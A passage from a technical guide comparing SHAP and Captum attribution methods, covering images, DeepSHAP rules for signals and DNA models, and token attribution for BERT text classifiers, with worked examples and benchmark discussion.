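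This rule removes most coalitions. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) gives an example with 50 features in a three-level hierarchy, where the number of coalitions falls from 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, to 4,096. But the number of forward passes rises quickly with depth. Each split takes two passes and creates four new cases to split, so a full hierarchy of depth d takes (2/3)(4ᵈ − 1) passes, or 170 for 16 blocks of 56 × 56 pixels and 43,690 for 256 blocks of 14 × 14.

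PartitionExplainer runs a limited number of model evaluations and uses them to split the regions with the largest scores. The pixels of an unsplit region share its score equally. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 evaluations, which gives a map with fine detail in a few places and large blocks elsewhere. PartitionExplainer can miss a region where one part raises the output and another lowers it by the same amount, because the region's total is then close to zero.

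The same forward passes can also explain several classes at once, since each pass returns the scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In SHAP's example, one run explains the four most likely classes for a bird photo: American egret, crane, heron and flamingo. IG needs a separate backward pass for each class at every step.

### Batching and memory in Captum

In Captum, the user groups pixels with a feature mask, and the library saves time by processing several perturbed images together. With 50 perturbations per evaluation, Shapley sampling on 196 patches calls the model about 100 times instead of 4,900. The model still processes the same number of perturbed images, but a graphics processor handles 50 at once much faster than one after another. KernelShap defaults to one perturbation per evaluation, which may leave most of the processor idle. The setting has to stay at 1 if the model returns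 a single number for the whole batch. SHAP has a similar batch size setting, which its image examples set to 50.

Larger batches need more memory. One image takes 0.6 MB as 32-bit numbers, so a batch of 50 IG steps needs 30 MB for the inputs alone. The 2,990 steps in Kokhlikyan and colleagues' timing test would need 1.8 GB. The network's layer outputs take much more. Gradient methods have to keep them until the backward pass, whereas forward-only methods can discard each output as soon as the later layers have used it.

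Captum can optionally process IG in chunks, so that memory use doesn't depend on the number of steps, though the total number of passes stays the same. If a user runs out of memory, this option is worth trying before reducing the number of steps, which would lower accuracy.

### What grouping does to the map

Grouping saves time but changes the scores. Suppose a bird classifier's output is the product of the visibility of the beak, neck and wing, each from 0 to 1. The beak and neck are in the left half of the image, and the wing is in the right half. All three are fully visible in the image and hidden in the baseline.

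| Method | Beak | Neck | Wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, three separate features | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Owen values, left and right halves split first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values, two halves as features | 1/2 for beak and neck together | | 1/2 |
| IG, added up over each half | 2/3 for beak and neck together | | 1/3 |

The Owen values rank the wing first only because of where the cut falls. If the bird stood further right, so that the cut separated the beak from the other two parts, the beak would get 1/2. The way SHAP divides an image into rectangles can therefore change the ranking, even with enough model evaluations to separate every part.

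IG scores are easier to convert from pixels to patches than Shapley values. All pixels change together along the line from baseline to input, so adding up a patch's pixel scores gives the same result as treating the patch as one feature. Adding up Shapley values can give a different result. In the example, the values for beak and neck add up to 2/3, but the left half gets 1/2 when treated as a single feature.

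A pixel ranking and a patch ranking contain different items. The 256 pixels in each patch tie in the patch map but are ranked separately in the pixel map, so Krishna and colleagues left the comparison of KernelSHAP with IG out of their image tests. To compare the two, a user can add up the IG scores within each patch that KernelSHAP used and rank the 196 totals. Both methods also need the same fill for hidden patches.

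Superpixels, which are patches that follow the outlines in a picture, reduce the mixing of object and background, but the explanation depends on how many are used. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification*, Keak (2026) ran LIME on a photo of a golden retriever. With 30 superpixels, some combined parts of the dog with the road, so the map highlighted both. With 100, the ears, eyes and mouth fell into different superpixels. With 200, the superpixels were too small to relate to parts of a dog.

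To isolate the effect of grouping pixels, Rashid and colleagues used an artificial model whose output is the visible share of the object. All object pixels then have the same Shapley value, and background pixels have a value of zero. Every pixel in a block that is half object gets half the correct object score, so the map is blurred at the object's edges even though the model is simple. Their own method, ShapBPT, is a separate Python package that keeps SHAP's budgeted splitting but replaces the rectangles with regions of similar colour. Its maps were more accurate than those from SHAP's rectangles at each budget they compared (100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations).

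### What to put in place of a hidden patch

SHAP's image masker can blur the hidden area or fill it by inpainting, which extends the surrounding colours inwards. Blurring removes detail but keeps the average colour, so a patch of plain blue sky hardly changes and will get a low score even if the model relies on it. Inpainting can convincingly remove a small object from a lawn, but when most of the image is hidden, there is little visible colour left to extend.

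Inpainting is also slow. In SHAP's ResNet50 example, 100 evaluations per image with inpainting took 10 seconds for two images, while 5,000 evaluations per image with blurring took 17 seconds. SHAP's *Explain PyTorch MobileNetV2 using the Partition* example ran 10,000 evaluations with blurring on one image in about 12 seconds.

Captum's perturbation methods usually replace the pixels they remove with zeros. Many PyTorch image models expect inputs with the average colour of the training images subtracted, so zeros represent a greyish tone, not black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to black pixels, such as those in a black cat's fur.

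*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) tests six fills on ordinary photos and satellite images. The method of the same name divides an image into nested light and dark shapes and runs KernelSHAP on the shapes. The paper measures faithfulness with two scores. The deletion score is the average probability of the predicted class as features are removed from most to least important, so lower is better. The insertion score is the same average as features are added back to the fill in the same order, so higher is better.

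| Fill | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the image | 0.252 | 0.882 |
| Mid-grey | 0.244 | 0.875 |
| Random noise | 0.197 | 0.852 |
| White | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| Blur | 0.192 | 0.822 |
| Black | 0.337 | 0.786 |

The black fill did worst on both measures, mainly because it made the satellite images unlike any the networks were trained on. None of the other fills was best on both. The scores don't show which fill gives the best explanation, because the same fill also replaced the missing shapes during the test. A fill that disrupts the network's predictions lowers the deletion score regardless of how good the explanation is.

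### Grad-CAM and occlusion

Grad-CAM is the cheapest of Captum's common image methods, at one forward and one backward pass. It scores positions in a late convolutional layer instead of pixels. In a ResNet, the last such layer produces hundreds of small maps, called channels, each with 7 × 7 cells for an image of this size. With A_k as channel k and f as the class score, Grad-CAM computes

map = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ, where wₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over the 49 cells

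A channel gets a large weight if increasing its activation would raise the class score, and the map has high values wherever such channels are active. The user then enlarges the map's 49 cells to the size of the image.

Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so Grad-CAM can locate a bird's head but can't separate the eye from the beak. It has no baseline and doesn't satisfy completeness, so its scores don't represent shares of the output. The original method also sets negative values to zero, which hides evidence against the class. Captum keeps the negative values by default.

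Captum's documentation describes Grad-CAM as a method designed for convolutional networks. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, but a user can still apply Grad-CAM by rearranging one layer's output into a grid. The results below suggest that this works less well.

Occlusion slides a rectangular window across the image, fills it with the baseline and records the change in the output. Captum averages the scores where windows overlap. A 16 × 16 pixel window takes 729 forward passes if it moves 8 pixels at a time and 196 if it moves 16. Occlusion works on any image model, but like ablation it can miss features that substitute for each other, such as a cat's two eyes. A larger window that covers both eyes would reveal their effect but also cover the nose.

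### Benchmarks on the same networks

Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared gradient and Shapley methods on three pretrained ImageNet networks. All the perturbation methods had a budget of 1,024 coalitions. The table shows the results for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

| Method | ResNet-50: deletion, insertion | Seconds per image | ViT-B/16: deletion, insertion | Seconds per image |
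|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.260, 0.705 | 0.01 | 0.408, 0.416 | 0.02 |
| IG | 0.142, 0.397 | 0.81 | 0.137, 0.654 | 3.05 |
| KernelSHAP, 50 superpixels | 0.227, 0.749 | 0.42 | 0.291, 0.818 | 1.35 |
| SHAP's rectangular partitions | 0.301, 0.869 | not reported | 0.244, 0.771 | not reported |
| ShapBPT | 0.182, 0.802 | 0.24 | 0.215, 0.866 | 0.34 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.131, 0.881 | 0.09 | 0.165, 0.892 | 0.16 |

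On ResNet-50, IG has the second-best deletion score and the worst insertion score. One likely reason is that IG's top pixels are scattered across the image. Removing them leaves grey specks that disturb the network wherever they fall, while adding them back doesn't produce a recognisable object. Insertion instead favours methods that score whole regions, so neither score alone is enough to show whether pixel methods or region methods are more faithful.

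The choice of regions matters as much as the choice of method. When the researchers replaced superpixels with regions from a simple split into light and dark, KernelSHAP's insertion score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.749 to 0.572, even though the estimator and sampling budget were the same.

Gradient methods aren't always faster. KernelSHAP took less time than IG on all three networks, even with 1,024 coalitions. Prabhakaran and colleagues don't report how many IG steps they used, so an unusually high number may explain the gap. Grad-CAM was by far the fastest method in the table.

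MorphoSHAP's good scores call for caution because the researchers tested it by adding and removing its own shapes, but tested the other methods on pixels or different regions. Some of the IG results also look wrong. For ResNet-50 on satellite images, IG's deletion and insertion scores match to three decimals, as do their standard deviations. On a bird dataset, IG's average deletion score over the three networks is 0.312, which is higher than any of the three individual scores. The ImageNet results for individual networks don't have these problems.

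Rashid and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 574 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, including SHAP's GradientExplainer and Captum's layer-wise relevance propagation. SHAP's rectangles had a slightly better insertion score than ShapBPT and a worse deletion score. They also measured how well each map overlapped with the outline of the object, and only Grad-CAM came close to ShapBPT. Overlap is a weaker test of faithfulness because a network may recognise an object from its surroundings. It also depends on the labels. Keak describes a photo of several pretzels in which LIME highlighted some of them but scored zero because the dataset had marked only one of the others.

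People's judgements differ from the insertion scores. Rashid and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to rank four maps for each of four images. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and SHAP's rectangles in 6%. Prabhakaran and colleagues showed 43 participants only the most important part of each image, with the same area visible for every method, and asked what the object was. Participants chose the right answer 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM and 81.6% with SHAP's rectangles. These two methods rank in the opposite order by insertion score on all three networks, so the regions that best restore a network's prediction aren't necessarily the ones that help a person recognise the object.

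## Signals and DNA sequences

Heart recordings, brain recordings and DNA sequences are long inputs in a fixed order. Two seconds of brain activity from 19 electrodes, measured 200 times per second, contain 7,600 values. A DNA sequence of 2,114 letters contains 8,456 values, because networks usually receive each letter as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. Researchers often use DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP or IG for inputs of this size. Two packages can return different results for a method of the same name with the same stated settings, because their code differs.

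### How DeepSHAP passes contributions back

DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP averages over baselines, calculates a multiplier for each input. This is the change in output that it assigns to each unit of change in that input. The input's score is its multiplier times its distance from the baseline. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, describe how the software combines multipliers from neighbouring layers:

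m(xᵢ → y) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → tⱼ) · m(tⱼ → y)

Here xᵢ is an input, y is the output and tⱼ are the units of a layer between them. The software starts at the output and applies the formula layer by layer back to the input. For a linear layer, the multipliers are the weights. For a non-linear unit, the multiplier under the Rescale rule is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

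Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(ReLU(x − 1) + 1), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The inner ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1/2. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 1 to 2, so its ratio is 1. The score for x is 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1, which equals the change in y.

In PyTorch, SHAP and Captum do this by modifying backpropagation. They attach hooks, which are pieces of code that run whenever a particular module does, and run the input and the baseline through the network. The hooks record the inputs and outputs of each non-linear module, then replace its gradient with the ratio during the backward pass. Each library uses a lookup table to choose the rule for each type of module.

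### When an operation has no rule

If the table has no rule for an operation, the ordinary gradient stays in place. This is correct for linear operations, whose gradient is the same everywhere, but can be badly wrong for non-linear ones. In the example above, both ReLUs have a gradient of 1 at x = 2, so without a rule for the inner one, x would get a score of 2 instead of 1. A missing rule can also hide a feature, as with the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x would get a score of zero.

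The table compares how the PyTorch code of SHAP and Captum handles common cases.

| Case | SHAP's DeepExplainer | Captum's DeepLiftShap |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, softplus, sigmoid, tanh, softmax, max pooling | has rules | has rules |
| Module of an unknown type | warns the user and keeps the ordinary gradient | keeps the ordinary gradient without a warning |
| ReLU called as a function, not a module | keeps the ordinary gradient | keeps the ordinary gradient |
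| One module used twice in the network | applies the values from the last use to both | stops with an error |
| Completeness | checks by default and stops if the gap exceeds 0.01 | returns the gap if the user asks for it |

Hooks attach to modules, so they miss function calls. A ReLU written as a direct call to PyTorch's relu function gives the same predictions as a ReLU module, but a hook can't attach to it. The time-series library tint, which is built on Captum, includes a warning that its tool for replacing non-linearities breaks on such calls. As an exception, Captum has a rule for calls to PyTorch's maximum function, described with the three-input network.

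Programmers also commonly reuse modules, for example by creating one ReLU and applying it after every layer. If the example network used a single ReLU module for both steps, the values from the outer step would overwrite those from the inner step. SHAP would then use a ratio of 1 for both and give x a score of 2, although its completeness check would detect the error. Creating a separate ReLU for each step fixes this without changing any predictions.

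Recurrent networks are harder to fix. An LSTM, a common type of network for signals, processes a sequence step by step and uses sigmoids and products to control what it keeps from earlier steps. According to Captum's documentation, its DeepLIFT code can't access the building blocks of PyTorch's built-in LSTM. IG and GradientSHAP are safer for such networks because they use ordinary gradients throughout and need no table of rules.

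The two completeness checks also differ in what they can detect. SHAP compares the summed scores with the output minus the average output for the background data, so a positive error for one baseline can cancel a negative error for another. If the user requests it, Captum calculates a separate gap for each pair of input and baseline, which prevents this. SHAP's limit is also fixed at 0.01, whatever the scale of the output. Rounding alone could exceed it for a model that predicts prices in dollars, while a model whose output changes by only 0.005 could pass with completely wrong scores.

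### The max pooling difference

Koenen and Wright compared their R package, innsight, with SHAP, Captum and other Python packages. They generated 1,600 small untrained networks from 32 designs and ran each network on 16 random inputs. The designs differed in activation function, pooling type, bias terms and number of outputs. The researchers treated average differences of up to 10⁻⁶ as rounding error.

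For DeepSHAP, innsight largely matched Captum 0.6.0 but differed from SHAP 0.44.0. The difference came mainly from max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small window of a signal or image. Max pooling is hard for DeepLIFT to handle because the largest value may be in different positions for the baseline and the input.

Suppose a window contains (2, 0) for the baseline and (1, 5) for the input. Its maximum rises from 2 to 5, and the software has to divide this change of 3 between the two positions.

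| Rule | First position | Second position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP's DeepExplainer | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate credit for each maximum | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Exact Shapley values | −0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

According to Koenen and Wright, SHAP uses the larger of the input's maximum and the baseline's maximum, while innsight and Captum use each maximum separately. Koenen and Wright don't give the arithmetic, so the second row is only one possible rule of that kind. Both it and SHAP's rule sum to 3, so a completeness check can't distinguish them. The ordinary gradient would fail the check. PyHealth, a library for medical data with its own DeepLIFT code, uses that gradient for operations other than ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

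Max pooling is common enough for this to matter. The network in SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example* has two max-pooling layers. However, Koenen and Wright measured differences in scores on untrained networks, so their results don't show how often the two libraries would rank features differently on a trained network.

Both libraries have changed since that test, so the current versions may no longer disagree. Scores can also change between versions of the same library. A bug report on GitHub describes a change between Captum 0.5.0 and 0.6.0 that left part of the DeepLIFT code reading only the first entry of a gradient. Users can test their own installation by building a network with a single max pooling layer, giving both libraries the window above and comparing the scores. They should repeat the test with input and baseline swapped, because a rule may treat rises and falls differently.

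### A DNA model with an unregistered layer

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* is a tutorial for a Python package that analyses DNA models. It compares the package's own version of DeepSHAP with Captum's on BPNet, a convolutional network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA. The version tested predicts binding by the protein GATA2. One output, the count head, predicts the total amount of binding, and another, the profile head, predicts how the binding is distributed over 1,000 positions.

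The tutorial places a strong binding site, AGATAAG, in the middle of a random sequence. The baselines are 20 shuffled copies that keep the same pairs of neighbouring letters. For the count head, the two packages gave identical attributions, with completeness gaps of about 10⁻⁷.

Even so, Captum's built-in check at first showed gaps between −2.3 and −3.8. These gaps came from a correction that users of DNA models often apply. Suppose a position has A in the sequence and C in the baseline, with multipliers of 0.5 for A and −0.2 for C. Replacing C with A adds 0.5 and removes −0.2, so the substitution contributes 0.7. By default, Captum returns 0.5 for A and 0.2 for C. A user who then keeps only the values for letters in the sequence loses the 0.2.

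The correction assigns the full 0.7 to A and also calculates what each of the other letters would have contributed in its place. Captum measures the gap after applying this correction, so the gap includes the scores of those absent letters. A simpler check is to add up the corrected scores of the letters in the sequence, which should equal the output minus the average baseline output.

Both packages returned the same wrong attributions for the profile head. To get one number to explain, the tutorial multiplies each position's logit by its softmax probability and adds up the products. Neither package had a rule for this multiplication, so the completeness gaps rose to between 0.66 and 1.40. Only tangermeme issued a warning.

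The ordinary gradient fails here because the logit and its probability both change. If the logit rises from 1 to 3 and the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, their product rises by 1.6. The gradient at the input gives 0.6 × 2 for the logit and 3 × 0.4 for the probability, a total of 2.4. The excess of 0.8 is the product of the two changes. Logits and their probabilities tend to rise together, which fits the tutorial's finding that the uncorrected attributions had too large a sum.

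The tutorial fixes this by putting the multiplication in its own module and registering a rule for it. The final addition has to stay outside that module because the rule requires a module's input and output to be the same size. tangermeme accepts new rules as an argument, whereas adding one to Captum meant editing an internal dictionary. After the fix, the gaps almost disappeared in both packages.

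For the strong binding site, the uncorrected and corrected attributions highlighted the same letters, but the corrected scores were much lower. For a weaker site, GATAA, the uncorrected attributions showed a clear pattern that disappeared after correction. The model also predicted hardly any peak there. A researcher who trusted the uncorrected attributions because they highlighted a known binding site would have overestimated the site's effect on the prediction.

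Closing the gap doesn't prove that the new rule divides the credit well. Each probability depends on the logits at all positions, but the rule credits the whole change in each product to the logit at that position. Captum's softmax rule makes a similar simplification. A direct test is to replace the binding site with other letters and see how much the prediction changes, which takes one extra forward pass per replacement.

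The tutorial didn't test SHAP. SHAP might not warn about unknown modules in this model, because it attaches hooks only to modules that contain no others, and the multiplication happens in a module that contains a softmax. But an average gap of about 0.9, as in this example, would far exceed SHAP's limit of 0.01 and stop the calculation.

Small gaps can also come from rounding. Running the count head on a graphics processor raised them from about 10⁻⁷ to as much as 10⁻⁴, and using double precision reduced them to about 10⁻¹⁶. The tutorial's rule of thumb is that gaps regularly above 0.01 suggest a missing rule, while gaps of 0.001 or less suggest rounding. Repeating the calculation in double precision is a good way to distinguish the two, because it shrinks gaps caused by rounding but not those caused by a missing rule.

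### Two versions of Integrated Gradients on heart recordings

In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) found that two time-series packages disagreed on IG, although IG needs no special rules and packages should therefore agree on it more easily. They trained a convolutional network to recognise right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from 12-channel recordings, then ran IG through both packages. TSInterpret uses Captum's version of IG, and SIGN-XAI-2 uses the version in Zennit, another PyTorch attribution library.

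Over 443 test recordings, the mean Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.14, and no recording had a correlation above 0.5. The two lists of the top 5% of data points had about 41% of their points in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.26. Both packages used a baseline of zero and 50 steps.

Neither package used SHAP for these scores, so this comparison doesn't test it. The difference more likely comes from the time-series packages built on Captum and Zennit, or from how the researchers called them, than from how the two libraries calculate IG. When Koenen and Wright compared both libraries directly with innsight, the IG results mostly coincided.

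Peter and colleagues don't identify a cause, and the settings they report don't explain the result. Captum offers several ways to approximate the integral in IG and Zennit offers only one, but at 50 steps that difference would rarely reverse a ranking. The two packages probably explained the same output of the same network, because plain gradients, occlusion, ablation and deconvolution gave identical results in both.

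A difference in signs would fit the numbers well. Suppose the two packages' scores for each data point were the same size, but their signs matched at only 41% of points, chosen at random. If positive and negative scores were equally common, the top 5% would overlap by 41% and the Spearman correlation would be 2 × 0.41 − 1, or about −0.18, close to the median of −0.17 that Peter and colleagues report.

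This pattern could arise if one package returned absolute values, or if it did not multiply the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is negative wherever the heart signal is below zero. Either mistake would have to affect only IG. This is only a hypothesis, but it can be tested quickly using completeness. With the same network, output and baseline, both sets of IG scores should have nearly the same sum, and absolute values or unmultiplied gradients would usually fail this test.

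Peter and colleagues note that only the Zennit-based scores highlighted the M-shaped wave that doctors use to recognise the condition. This makes those scores more plausible but doesn't show that they are correct, since the network may have relied on another part of the signal.

### What averaging does to agreement

The heart study compared scores for individual data points, but agreement can be much higher when studies first combine the scores for each channel. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, used DeepLIFT to explain a network that detects brief awakenings in sleep recordings. As a check, they compared DeepLIFT with Captum's GradientSHAP on one randomly chosen event from one patient.

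Within most channels, the two methods agreed only weakly about which moments mattered. But when the researchers added up each channel's positive scores over time, the two methods' channel rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Both methods' top three channels recorded muscle activity, abdominal breathing and left eye movement.

These results are compatible because adding scores over time discards their timing. Suppose one method scores the breathing channel 3, 2, 1, 0 at four moments and the muscle channel 1, 1, 0, 0, and another method gives the same scores in reverse order. The two methods' scores have a correlation over time of −1 in each channel, but both methods' totals are 6 for breathing and 2 for muscle activity, so they rank the channels identically.

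A developer who wants to know which sensors the network uses can rely on channel totals. But the sleep specialists in the study had to decide whether one particular awakening was real, using a display that marked individual moments as relevant, so the weak agreement over time mattered more to them. The correlation of 0.93 comes from a single event, which is too little evidence to expect the same in other recordings.

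The baseline may have contributed to the disagreement across time points. Kraft and colleagues used random noise with the same average and spread for every channel, and warned that this could produce artefacts because the channels differ so much. A random baseline makes each score depend partly on the noise value at that moment. Adding up scores over many moments reduces this effect but can't remove an error that affects a whole channel in the same way.

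*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models in Depression Detection* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) shows that averaging scores doesn't always produce agreement. Šarčević and Frid split 70 patients and 70 healthy people into five groups and trained five networks on the participants' brain recordings, testing each network on a different group. To rank the 19 electrodes, they ran several of Captum's methods on two-second windows, took the absolute value of each score, and averaged over time, participants and networks.

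Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of feature pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. IG and Grad-CAM had a tau of 0.93, so they ordered about 96% of pairs alike. DeepSHAP's tau with the other methods was only 0.36 to 0.44, so it agreed with each of them on about 70% of pairs.

The electrode ranking that the researchers call Grad-CAM probably comes largely from gradient times input, which makes the value of 0.93 less surprising. Grad-CAM can't score individual electrodes, so they supplemented it with gradient times input, which also agreed strongly with IG in Krishna and colleagues' experiments.

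Šarčević and Frid attribute DeepSHAP's different ranking to its basis in Shapley values. But DeepSHAP doesn't evaluate any coalitions, and other features of the study could explain the difference. The researchers ran IG only on recordings that the network had correctly classified as positive, but describe the DeepSHAP sample simply as test recordings. Their network design, InceptionTime, normally includes max pooling in every block, so SHAP's version of DeepSHAP might have given yet another ranking.

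IG's baseline seems a less likely cause, because changing it had little effect on the electrode ranking. Šarčević and Frid used 40 randomly chosen training windows for each network as DeepSHAP's background data, because a smaller set could make the scores unstable and the full training set would take too long.

The researchers scaled each channel to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so at any given moment the average of 40 independent windows would typically differ from zero by roughly 1/√40, or about 0.16. With 10 windows the difference would be 0.32, and reducing it to 0.08 would take 160 windows. Explaining 4,000 test windows with 40 baselines takes 160,000 comparisons. Each comparison runs two windows through the network, which makes 320,000 forward passes, compared with 400,000 for IG with 100 steps.

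Repeating the analysis with a different random set of 40 windows would show whether 40 is enough. If the electrode ranking stayed the same, sampling error in the background data couldn't explain why DeepSHAP disagrees with the other methods.

The researchers' averaging method also affects the ranking. A channel whose scores alternate between +1 and −1 has an average absolute score of 1, even though its signed average is 0. Taking absolute values therefore prevents random errors from cancelling, which can raise a noisy channel's rank. Signed averages avoid this, but they can hide a channel that raises the output for some patients and lowers it for others. Reporting both averages would help distinguish these cases.

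DeepSHAP also spread its scores more evenly across the electrodes than the other methods did. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all scores are equal, was 0.185, compared with 0.216 to 0.234 for the others. Šarčević and Frid mistakenly interpret the low value as a sign of concentration. When scores are close together, small differences between methods can change the order of several electrodes.

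Shapley sampling could help settle which ranking is closer to the Shapley values. If the user treats each electrode's whole signal as one feature, there are only 19 features, and 25 random orders take 475 forward passes per window and baseline. This is practical for a few dozen windows, and Shapley sampling needs no rules for max pooling or any other operation.

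## Text classifiers

Images and signals are already lists of numbers, but a sentence has to be converted into numbers before a network can process it. A tokeniser splits the sentence into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a transformer network that Google released in 2018, then looks up each token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the standard version. SHAP's usual method for text changes the tokens, while Captum's gradient methods work on the embeddings.

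SHAP's project page explains a sentiment classifier's output for the sentence "What a great movie! ...if you have no taste." BERT's tokeniser splits it into 14 tokens, five of them punctuation marks, and adds a special token at each end. The classifier bases its prediction on the first special token.

### The sentence in SHAP

According to SHAP's *Partition explainer*, PartitionExplainer is the default for both text and images. To hide a token, SHAP's text masker replaces it with the tokeniser's mask token, which BERT learned to treat as a gap. If the tokeniser has no mask token, the masker uses an ellipsis, and it can replace a run of hidden tokens with a single mask, according to SHAP's documentation. The masker returns only one version of each masked sentence, so SHAP uses the fully masked sentence as the baseline and has no background data to average over.

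The explainer also needs a hierarchy of token groups, which SHAP builds by joining neighbouring tokens into larger and larger groups, using rules that tend to keep clauses together. It then computes Owen values from the top of the hierarchy down, as it does for the rectangles of an image.

Suppose the fully masked sentence has log-odds of 0 for positive sentiment. "What a great movie!" adds 4 and "no taste." subtracts 2. The joke works only when both of these and "...if you have" are visible, and it subtracts another 6. The log-odds of the whole sentence are therefore −4. If the first split comes after the exclamation mark, the scores are:

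| Method | "What a great movie!" | "...if you have" | "no taste." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, three parts | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Owen values | 1 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Owen values, first split only | 1 | −5 for both together | |

The first half raises the log-odds by 4 when the second half is hidden and lowers them by 2 when it is visible, so on average it raises them by 1. The second half lowers them by 2 or 8, an average of 5. Shapley values divide the joke's −6 equally among the three parts, while Owen values assign −3 to the first half and −1.5 to each part of the second. Ranked by absolute value, the first two parts tie under Shapley values, while "What a great movie!" comes last under Owen values.

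If the explainer stops after the first split, it divides the −5 equally among the nine tokens in the second half. Each gets about −0.56, so "if" gets the same score as "taste".

According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, computing exact Owen values takes quadratic time in the number of features if the hierarchy is balanced, while exact Shapley values take exponential time. The formula from the image section gives 170 forward passes for 16 tokens, 682 for 32 and 174,762 for 512, the most that BERT accepts. PartitionExplainer's default budget of 500 evaluations is enough to score each token separately in a short sentence but not in a long review. A token ranking for a long review can therefore contain many ties caused by the budget rather than the model.

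One advantage of the groups, as SHAP's documentation explains, is that a group's total doesn't depend on what happens when the explainer separates its members. In the example, the first half gets 1 regardless of how the model would respond to "great" without "movie". For a linear model, the Owen values equal the ordinary Shapley values.

Users can replace the automatic groups with their own. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* describes CoalitionExplainer, which accepts any nested hierarchy, including one that splits a group into more than two parts. A group with K parts needs on the order of 2ᴷ evaluations, so CoalitionExplainer works best with a few phrases per level. A contributor on GitHub disputes the terminology, arguing that PartitionExplainer computes Winter values, which extend Owen values to groups within groups.

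### The sentence in Captum

A token's number is only its position in the vocabulary. If "great" is number 2,307, the token at 2,308 needn't have a similar meaning, and there is no token at 2,307.5. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change in the input, so it is meaningless for token numbers, and PyTorch doesn't compute gradients for whole-number inputs. Gradient methods use the token embeddings instead, because their values can change by any amount.

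Captum's LayerIntegratedGradients class takes the token IDs of the sentence and a baseline, runs both through the embedding layer, and applies IG to the embeddings. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of tokens, but each pass takes longer for a long text.

The result is 768 scores per token. Adding them up gives one score for the token and preserves completeness. Some users take the L2 norm instead (the square root of the summed squares), which can reverse a ranking. For example, with two embedding dimensions, a token with scores of 3 and −3 has a sum of 0 and a norm of 4.2, while a token with scores of 1 and 1 has a sum of 2 and a norm of 1.4. The norm also loses the sign, so you can't tell from it whether a word made the review look better or worse.

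There are three common baselines:

- Zero vectors are simple, but they don't correspond to any token, and they also give scores to the special tokens at the ends.
- Padding tokens normally fill up short texts, and BERT receives an instruction to ignore them. As a baseline, they usually stand in positions that the network still pays attention to, which did not happen in training.
- Mask tokens match SHAP's default for BERT. If the user leaves the special tokens unchanged, IG gives them zero.

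If the network in the invented example multiplied the strengths of the three parts at every point between the baseline and the sentence, IG would return the Shapley values (2, −2 and −4) because no part appears more than once in the product. A real BERT network is far less regular between these two points, so IG and Shapley values can differ even with the same baseline.

### What masking does to a sentence

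Hiding "no" in the example leaves "if you have … taste", which reads as a compliment, and the model's response to that phrase counts towards the score for "no". This may be a fair measure of the word's effect, but many other coalitions leave only fragments, such as "a", "if" and a full stop. A Shapley value gives equal weight to every number of hidden tokens, so on average half of them are hidden. BERT's developers replaced about 12% of tokens with the mask token during its original training, and sentiment training usually contains no mask tokens.

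The classifier's probability for the fully masked sentence, which SHAP's plots show as the base value, is worth checking separately. If a classifier gives the masked sentence a 90% probability of being positive and gives "A wonderful film" 95%, the words share only five percentage points, and "wonderful" looks unimportant even if the model responds strongly to it in real reviews.

Replacing several hidden tokens with one mask also changes the input by moving later words to earlier positions, and BERT uses word position. Captum's ablation and Shapley methods have the same problems if the user gives them a mask-token baseline. IG avoids incomplete sentences, but it runs the model on mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to any sentence.

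### When the two rankings contain different items

BERT's tokeniser splits rarer words into pieces. Suppose it splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", each with a score of −2, while "dull" is a single token with −3. "Dull" ranks first among tokens, but adding the piece scores gives "unwatchable" −6 and puts it first among words. Averaging them would put "dull" first again. A comparison therefore has to specify how piece scores are combined into word scores. It also has to match repeated words by their position in the sentence.

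When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, users can add up the pieces' IG scores to get a score for the word, just as they can add up pixel scores for an image patch. For ordinary Shapley values, they should instead hide the whole word at once, using a feature mask in Captum. Owen values for the pieces add up correctly if the pieces form a group in the hierarchy.

Interpreto, a newer library for language models, scores whole words by default because word pieces and special tokens can be hard to interpret. The library comparison in *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) lists neither SHAP nor Captum as offering a choice between tokens, words and sentences, so users of either may have to group tokens themselves.

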